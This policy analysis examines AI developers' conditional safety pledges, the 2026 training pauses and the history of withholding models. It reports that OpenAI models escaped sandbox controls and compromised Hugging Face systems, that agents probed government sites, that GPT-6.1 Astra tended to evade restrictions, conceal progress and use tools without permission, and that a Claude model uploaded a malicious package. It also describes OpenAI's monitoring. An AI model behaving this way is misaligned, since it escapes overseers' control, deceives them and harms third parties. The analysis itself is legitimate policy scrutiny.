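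Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, describes a collective action problem, in which one party's effort achieves little unless the others make it too. The public's safety depends on the total risk from all developers. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped.

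Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The same remark appears in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. So by its own account, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before any rival had undone it, because it expected that one might.

Whether a lone pause would make things worse depends on the rivals and the source of the danger. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a cautious leader can raise the risk by letting a careless rival win, whereas in Gan's three-company model even a lone slowdown lowers the risk. The effect on safety research is harder to judge. A company that stops training can still study its existing models, but the longer it waits, the less they resemble the ones that cause concern.

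The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For some dangers, the two hardly differ. If an AI could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry at all times, whether or not other companies do.

For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plans fall far short of the industry standard. The standard calls for a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it for that purpose, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published Risk Reports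 that at least one outside expert reviews. The company wrote in February that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Anthropic can complete everything on its own list no matter how dangerous the model turns out to be. The old pledge was about the outcome, and it meant there would be no model if the safeguards were inadequate.

### Three conditions for restraint

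An appendix to the policy keeps a remnant of the pledge in three commitments that apply only if rivals are behind or take comparable precautions. Two of them concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If models' effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

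| Situation | What triggers the commitment | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
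| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost it about the same or less | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first trigger is the hardest for outsiders to verify because it depends on what rivals have built but not released, and the policy doesn't specify how many months count as "soon". The commitment also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a lead, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic believes.

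The second trigger requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Evidence about some competitors is improving. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations were starting to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. Their findings may show whether OpenAI is careful, but they won't provide evidence about xAI or a Chinese developer.

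Anthropic can check the third trigger most easily, because companies often publish their safeguards. But that commitment asks the least of it.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

The commitments leave a gap, because neither of the first two applies when two companies are in a close race and one of them is careless. Close races are the most dangerous kind in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

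By November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). That satisfies the first half of the first trigger. The second half seems not to be met, since Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google DeepMind had just credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. The second trigger would require convincing safety arguments from every rival at that level. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the capability for which it wrote these commitments without being obliged to delay.

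### Was the change justified?

A company that expects to break a promise misleads everyone who relies on that promise, including its own staff and any government deciding whether to legislate. Anthropic can fairly say it changed the policy openly, before a crisis, and gave its reasons. A conditional promise may also have an advantage over an unconditional one. If Anthropic will hold back only when others do, a rival that wants Anthropic to hold back has a reason to be careful itself. Restraint lasts for a similar reason in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm knows the other would respond to a breach by racing again.

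That advantage disappears if rivals cannot tell when the conditions hold, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know either. The commitments also contain no threat against careless rivals, who lose only the chance that Anthropic will be more careful. They may not want that.

The Center for AI Safety lists the withdrawal among its reasons for calling Anthropic unsafe. The most serious criticism is that an exception for when rivals keep going removes most of the cases in which anyone would want the promise. A company with no competitor near loses little by pausing and might do it without having promised. The promise matters when pausing would lose the company customers and position, which mostly happens when rivals keep going. The company also decides whether the exception applies, at the moment when it has the most to gain from using it.

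How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge under pressure. If it would have dropped the pledge as soon as keeping it became expensive, the new policy only let the public find this out sooner. Nobody can know whether it would have, because that situation never arose.

Anthropic could still reverse the withdrawal, so it is not lock-in, at least formally. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could propose restoring the pledge at any time, and the board could approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Restoring the pledge's credibility would take longer, because rivals and regulators would reasonably expect Anthropic to withdraw it again the next time it became inconvenient.

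### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

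Both companies make some of their precautions depend on competitors, but they differ in what happens when nobody can tell what those competitors are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it confirms that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

The fourth condition limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, because they must stay above those of the rival that prompted the change. But they could fall almost to that level, and the least careful company with a dangerous model would then set the standard for OpenAI too. Of the four conditions, outsiders could most easily enforce the requirement to announce any adjustment, because they could embarrass a company they caught making one in secret.

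OpenAI added the clause in a broader revision that also changed how it handled the risk of persuasion and manipulation. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that dealing with persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service seemed reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to test before release.

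The framework was still in use in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks while announcing a separate document on legal compliance. In August the company said it would revise the framework, a change that Constantin (2026) described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since tightened its controls at each stage from training to release, but it is unclear whether the clause on rivals is still in force.

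Google DeepMind set a looser condition. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless the whole field applies them. The company therefore presented these as recommendations for the industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It gave no criteria for this decision and did not promise to announce the result. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so these terms may no longer apply.

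By early 2026, three leading developers had written into their policies some version of the idea that one company's caution does less good if others do not share it. Their actions later that year fit those policies poorly.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in the second half of the year:

| Slowdown | What stopped or waited | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
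| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | A break-in by its own models, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, from late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model missed two safety criteria |
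| Anthropic, November to at least January | The first stage of training for its next generation of models | A higher standard of safety, with no specific incident |

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed an accident during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restored this work case by case.

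On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

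During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and says that its security changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

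OpenAI's August slowdown was partly a response to its models breaking into another firm's systems, which gave it strong reasons to act even without a pledge. But its framework also played a part. OpenAI had decided in advance that Critical ability would require stronger safeguards, and it applied that rule before it had finished testing Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points to a precedent in June, when OpenAI tightened controls as its models approached the top threshold for biology. It also cites Axios, which described the August slowdown as possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over hacking risk.

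This is some evidence against Anthropic's reasoning for changing its policy. OpenAI's rule applied whether or not its competitors followed, except under the clause on careless rivals, and it helped slow the company down even though this put it at a considerable disadvantage.

The delay was short, though. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. Customers were using GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about five weeks after OpenAI first suspected that it was so dangerous. The rule made OpenAI add safeguards and take a few more weeks, but nobody has seen whether the company would still follow it if that meant waiting a year.

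OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 20. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to unexpected behaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and called it the second in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

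This second pause was more clearly a response to an incident, and it shows that the August measures had not solved the problem. On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

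### A model held back, and a cheaper one released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but put it on hold just before its developer conference on September 29, because the model had not met the company's standards for staying within its authority and telling users clearly what it had done. 虎嗅网's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry's week, says that in tests the model tended to evade restrictions, conceal its progress and try to use tools without permission.

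OpenAI took this precaution after finding the fault in testing, before the public could use the model. But it soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6.1 Astra on the main tasks for AI agents at a fifth of the price, so customers could get much of the withheld model's ability anyway. Sol's release did little to undo this precaution if the danger lay in Astra's habit of exceeding its authority and Sol lacked that habit, but the delay achieved much less if the danger lay in the ability itself.

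The training pauses were similarly limited, because they delayed future models but let companies keep selling finished ones. The cost to a company therefore appears only later, if at all. On September 23, in the middle of the second pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released a new Claude Opus, as 钛媒体's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战，“是兄弟就砍一刀”* reported the next day.

### Anthropic's delay

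On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had caused the delay.

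The company plans to use the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leaders. It had also postponed some launches by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it improved the programs that detect misuse.

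Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors. Constantin reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. How much this slows research depends on how often such models appear. If one arrived every eight weeks, each would be unavailable for a quarter of its time as the newest model, but research would slow by less than a quarter because researchers could keep using its predecessor.

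Six weeks is a large part of a lead that seldom exceeds a few months, and it matters more than it would have a year earlier. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. But the finished model may be less than six weeks late, because Anthropic can use the time for work that would also help its training. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), this work includes cleaning up its pretraining data.

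This is the clearest case of precaution among the slowdowns in 2026, though Anthropic's circumstances may have contributed. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of the Python programming language. The recent share sale had also left Anthropic better able to afford a wait than most companies. Amodei presented the measures as a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in legislation that would slow every developer, which he proposed in the same essay. The delay was still real, but a company with less money or no law to promote might not have done the same.

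The Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have required the delay, and defenders of the new policy can point out that Anthropic held back without being bound by a pledge. But the company also chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress to end it. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to compare its safeguards with a published list.

### Did rivals slow down too?

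Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, which is consistent with its release of a new Claude Opus in September. Anthropic may have been right that it did not share OpenAI's problem, which began when OpenAI failed to contain its own models.

The pause does not seem to have driven OpenAI's customers away. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that so many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A shortage of computing power may even have made a pause cheaper, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Rivals may still have gained some of the people OpenAI turned away, but that would have been due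 to the shortage rather than the pause.

At a staff meeting reported the same day, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement looked difficult. In October, OpenAI called for developers to pace AI development collectively, alongside government measures. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay asking companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence. These statements support a common slowdown, but none commits OpenAI to slow down in response to Anthropic.

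On November 29, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited the advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to slow. The remark came first, so it cannot show how Google DeepMind will respond to the delay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, but the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, because Constantin's report of the essay appeared at 4:34 p.m. New York time, about half an hour after trading ended.

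By December 5, five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether rivals would use the delay to get ahead. Developers rarely announce when a training run begins, and a competitor that sped up in December might not reveal it until it released a model months later. Any change in Anthropic's sales would also take time to appear, because it still sells its current models. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If it waits longer while a competitor releases a stronger model, it will be in roughly the situation it cited in February as its reason for dropping the pledge.

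## What happens when a developer withholds a model?

A developer can finish a model and then limit who may use it, rather than pause training. OpenAI did this with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each time, another developer built a comparable model within months. Critics conclude that withholding fails, while supporters reply that it succeeds if people use the delay to prepare.

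### The interval test

These two claims are compatible. Let *T* be the interval from the start of the restriction until the people whom the developer wanted to exclude can get a comparable model. Let *D* be the time that defenders, such as software makers or the police, need to prepare. If they start as soon as the restriction begins, the public faces the danger unprotected for

*D* − *T*,

or not at all if *T* is at least as long as *D*. Without the restriction, the public would go unprotected for the whole of *D*.

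Suppose software makers need six months to repair their products, and a rival releases a comparable model after four. The public then goes unprotected for two months instead of six. But if the software makers do nothing until the rival's release, the public still goes unprotected for six months, and the restriction has only postponed the harm. The critics' claim is about the length of *T*, so the case for withholding is weaker if a rival quickly matches the model. That doesn't settle the case, because the supporters' claim is about what people do during *T*.

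### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a passage of text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, listed misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing among the company's concerns. OpenAI released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training code and the data. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce its results, but expected the restriction to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

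Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academic specialists to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

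OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, and shared the full model with selected research partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases gave time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

For six months, other organisations followed OpenAI in limiting releases, though no agreement required them to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large, but nobody had yet released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI adopted a similar staged approach, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own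 text generator.

It ended later that August, when two master's students at Brown University released a full-size copy. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that neither student had worked on language models before and values the computing, which Google supplied, at about $50,000. The group also adapted published code from Grover, the text generator built by the Washington team, which had also held back its largest versions.

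The students acknowledged the risk of misuse but argued that many others could do what they had done, and that a release would help defenders because large language models were the best available tools for spotting machine-written text. They disagreed with OpenAI more about the effects of a release than about whether misuse mattered. As in the unilateralist's curse, any one group able to release a full-size model could decide the matter for the rest.

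OpenAI released the full model in November, nearly nine months after announcing it. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete test case.

By then, the delay had also allowed time for research on GPT-2. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version with 774 million parameters, so releasing the full model added little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

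Work on detecting machine-written text had made less progress. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but the company thought practical use would probably require 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. To see why, suppose that one article in a thousand is machine-written and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. Among 100,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 4,995 genuine ones, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. At 99.9 percent accuracy, half of its alarms would still be false.

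The interval of a little over six months was thus too short for defenders to develop reliable detection. This seems to have done little harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. The staged release helped to show this, since people had used the 774-million-parameter version for more than two months without evident abuse before OpenAI released the full model, which readers found barely more convincing.

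Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, has since become more cautious about using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also warned that governments rarely give back powers, though he still supports OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that they monitor AI more systematically.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

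DALL-E 2 turned written descriptions into pictures. Before releasing it, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for faults. One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that about 400 people initially had access, for non-commercial use only. The feared harms included pornography, political deepfakes (fabricated images of real people or events) and pictures that reinforced stereotypes.

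OpenAI also filtered requests and images, and kept the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. These precautions seem to have worked for DALL-E 2 itself. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote that they knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images from it.

But OpenAI had warned in its document on risks that merely demonstrating the technology might lead others to invest in it. The London company Stability AI was soon testing a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* lists DALL-E 2 among the model's influences. Stability AI also limited access at first, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

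On August 22, 2022, a little over four months after OpenAI published its DALL-E 2 paper, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, noted that the model resembled DALL-E except that "they released the whole thing". People could run it on a good home computer. It came with a filter to block unwanted images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust the filter, and the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Some used it to make realistic pornography, and Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rules against non-consensual intimate images.

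Stability AI's makers and partners said openly that their priorities differed from OpenAI's. An organiser of LAION, the group that assembled the training images, described the mission as "100% open. 100% free." The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, asked in an interview with Mercury whether people wanted such a powerful technology "in the hands of the big tech guys". He also complained that OpenAI's restrictions shut out everyone in Ukraine (Smith, 2023, *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*). OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it hard to offer access consistent with its mission, and that it was working to reach more of them.

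When critics brought up the pornography, Mostaque said some people are "simply unpleasant and weird, but that’s humanity". He did not deny that misuse would happen, but he gave it less weight than the benefit to people who would otherwise have no access. Better evidence about how much misuse there would be might therefore not have changed his mind.

OpenAI meanwhile opened DALL-E 2 in steps:

| Date in 2022 | Access to DALL-E 2 |
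|---|---|
| April | About 400 people |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 new users a week |
| July 20 | Invitations to a million people over the coming weeks |
| August 22 | *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion to the public* |
| September 28 | No waiting list |
| November 3 | Developers can build DALL-E into their own products |

OpenAI was already widening access to DALL·E before Stable Diffusion came out. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) had announced the million invitations a month earlier. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes that change to better filters and better detection of misuse, which OpenAI had developed by watching how people used the system. Competition may still have affected the pace from the start. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that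 some colleagues had wanted to release the model because they saw others catching up. OpenAI also kept its filters in place and its weights private, so it gave up only part of the original restriction.

The improved filters made DALL-E 2 safer but did nothing for the victims of images made with Stable Diffusion. Protecting those victims required effective rules on websites, laws against intimate deepfakes, and police willing to enforce them. Casper and colleagues wrote that policy work on deepfakes had focused on misinformation, and that police had told some victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline". The interval was far shorter than defenders needed, and they spent little of it on these protections, so OpenAI's restriction mostly postponed the harm to these victims.

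Casper and colleagues blame OpenAI for showing that the idea worked and publishing many of the details, and Stability AI for taking ineffective precautions. They accept that somebody would probably have built an image generator open to such abuse eventually, but argue that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers a better chance to keep up. By the interval test, the delay would have helped only if they had used it to do so.

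In November 2022 Stability AI introduced restrictions of its own. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2 of Stable Diffusion made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities or sexual content, partly because the company had cleaned up the training data. The change did not affect copies of version 1 that people had already downloaded. OpenAI could have narrowed access to DALL-E 2 again at any time because it ran the model on its own servers, but no developer can recall weights once they are public. Releasing weights is therefore a much clearer case of lock-in than Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

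### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company feared the model could power cyberattacks if software makers did not first test it against their own defences. Anthropic gave these companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the unofficial guide mythos.one, its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security and networking companies, and the Linux Foundation, which supports freely available software. More than 40 other organisations took part, and Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits.

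Defensive work had begun before the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) noted that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The best independent evidence on the model's abilities comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried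 no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

OpenAI caught up within about a month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first comparison, and AISI later published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | Expert-level tasks passed | Company network taken over | Industrial network taken over |
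|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts, 3 of 10 in later results | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

GPT-5.5 was about level with the model Anthropic had announced in April, though Anthropic soon had a stronger version. OpenAI did not need to copy any particular breakthrough. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI believes these abilities increasingly come from general improvements in how well models program and work independently. If so, withholding one model does little to stop other leading developers from building models with the same abilities.

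A matching model from OpenAI ends the interval only if it is available to the people Anthropic excluded. AISI measured what GPT-5.5 could do, not what a criminal could get it to do despite any safeguards. Open-weight models matter more here because their developers cannot control who uses them, and users can remove their safeguards.

AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on a set of short cyber tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the gap across AISI's analysis at four to seven months. If that range applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have reached its level between early August and early November 2026.

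AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models then far exceeded that trend. If Mythos Preview were, for example, one doubling ahead of the trend, an open-weight developer that was normally four months behind and kept to the old trend would take almost nine months to match it. But if the whole field was moving onto a faster trend, the gap might not widen. AISI did not know which was happening, but it warned that open models could soon have similar capabilities, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

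Some writers think the date hardly matters. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that free models are already extremely useful for several kinds of attack. It also cites a warning that AI is making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated, issued by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This shows that attackers had substantial help without Mythos Preview, but not that the help was equally good. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished the simulated attack on the company network.

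When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, it also said it wanted users eventually to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it released two models of the same class with safeguards, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Fable passed high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos answered some of them. The release fits Anthropic's stated plan, but that plan does not explain why the release came so soon after OpenAI had caught up.

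Later versions have kept this division. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 with the same arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has therefore moved from withholding a model to refusing particular uses of it.

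### Did defenders have enough time?

Of the three restrictions, the one on Mythos Preview has the best chance of passing the interval test, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whether the attacker uses Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model. The basic measures that AISI recommended in April, such as regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough activity logs, also help whichever model the attacker uses. OpenAI's image filters, by contrast, protected only DALL-E 2.

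Defenders need time to find each flaw, repair it, and get users to install the repair. Project Glasswing mainly shortens the first two steps. Suppose a repair takes six weeks and most users install it within another three months, for a total of about four and a half months. An interval of seven months is then long enough, while an interval of four months leaves users exposed for about two weeks. A hospital with old equipment might need a year to finish, so it would be exposed for five to eight months. That is still better than twelve, but a published repair can also alert attackers to the flaw in systems that nobody has updated.

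These repair times are illustrative. The number of flaws that Mythos Preview found shows how much work defenders had to do, but the benefit of withholding the model depends on how many repairs users had installed before attackers could get a comparable one. A large backlog of unrepaired flaws would mean that the software industry could not make full use of the extra time Anthropic gave it.

### What openness offers

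Withholding a model also raises an objection about who controls the technology, which would stand even if every restriction lasted long enough. Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, places releases on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and harder for anyone to control. Keeping systems more closed leaves decisions about a technology used worldwide to a few large companies, often Western ones, whose interests and cultural assumptions then shape it.

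Project Glasswing illustrates the concern about power. Some of the largest technology companies could examine their products with a model that smaller competitors could not buy. Including the Linux Foundation spread the benefit, because many organisations use free software, but Anthropic still decided which defenders to trust.

Scrutiny bears more directly on the interval test, because it can shorten the time defenders need. Researchers who have the weights can study the model itself and build tools from it, as the Brown students hoped others would do to detect machine-written text, while researchers limited to a company's website can do little more than enter requests and examine the results. But an open release gives up the interval. If withholding would have given defenders six months, and they need longer than that, an open release leaves the public exposed for less time only if it shortens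 the defenders' work by more than six months. That is more plausible for a model like GPT-2, which many outsiders could study and few could use to do serious harm, than for one that finds flaws in every major operating system.

OpenAI's caution in 2019 may also have made later models less open. Solaiman's timeline of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that closed and limited access became more common after the staged release of GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. This could be path dependence, if OpenAI's example made secrecy respectable and each company that followed reinforced it. But models were also becoming more capable and more expensive to train, and OpenAI had started selling access to them, so large companies had reasons to stop giving their best models away even without the example of GPT-2.

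## What happens when a developer refuses a customer or a use?

A developer that sells a model can still refuse particular customers or uses. The customer can then look for another supplier, so the effect of the refusal depends on who replaces the developer and on what terms. Google and Anthropic have each refused military work that competitors then took over, and xAI supplied images of a kind that its main rivals prohibit.

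### Google and Project Maven

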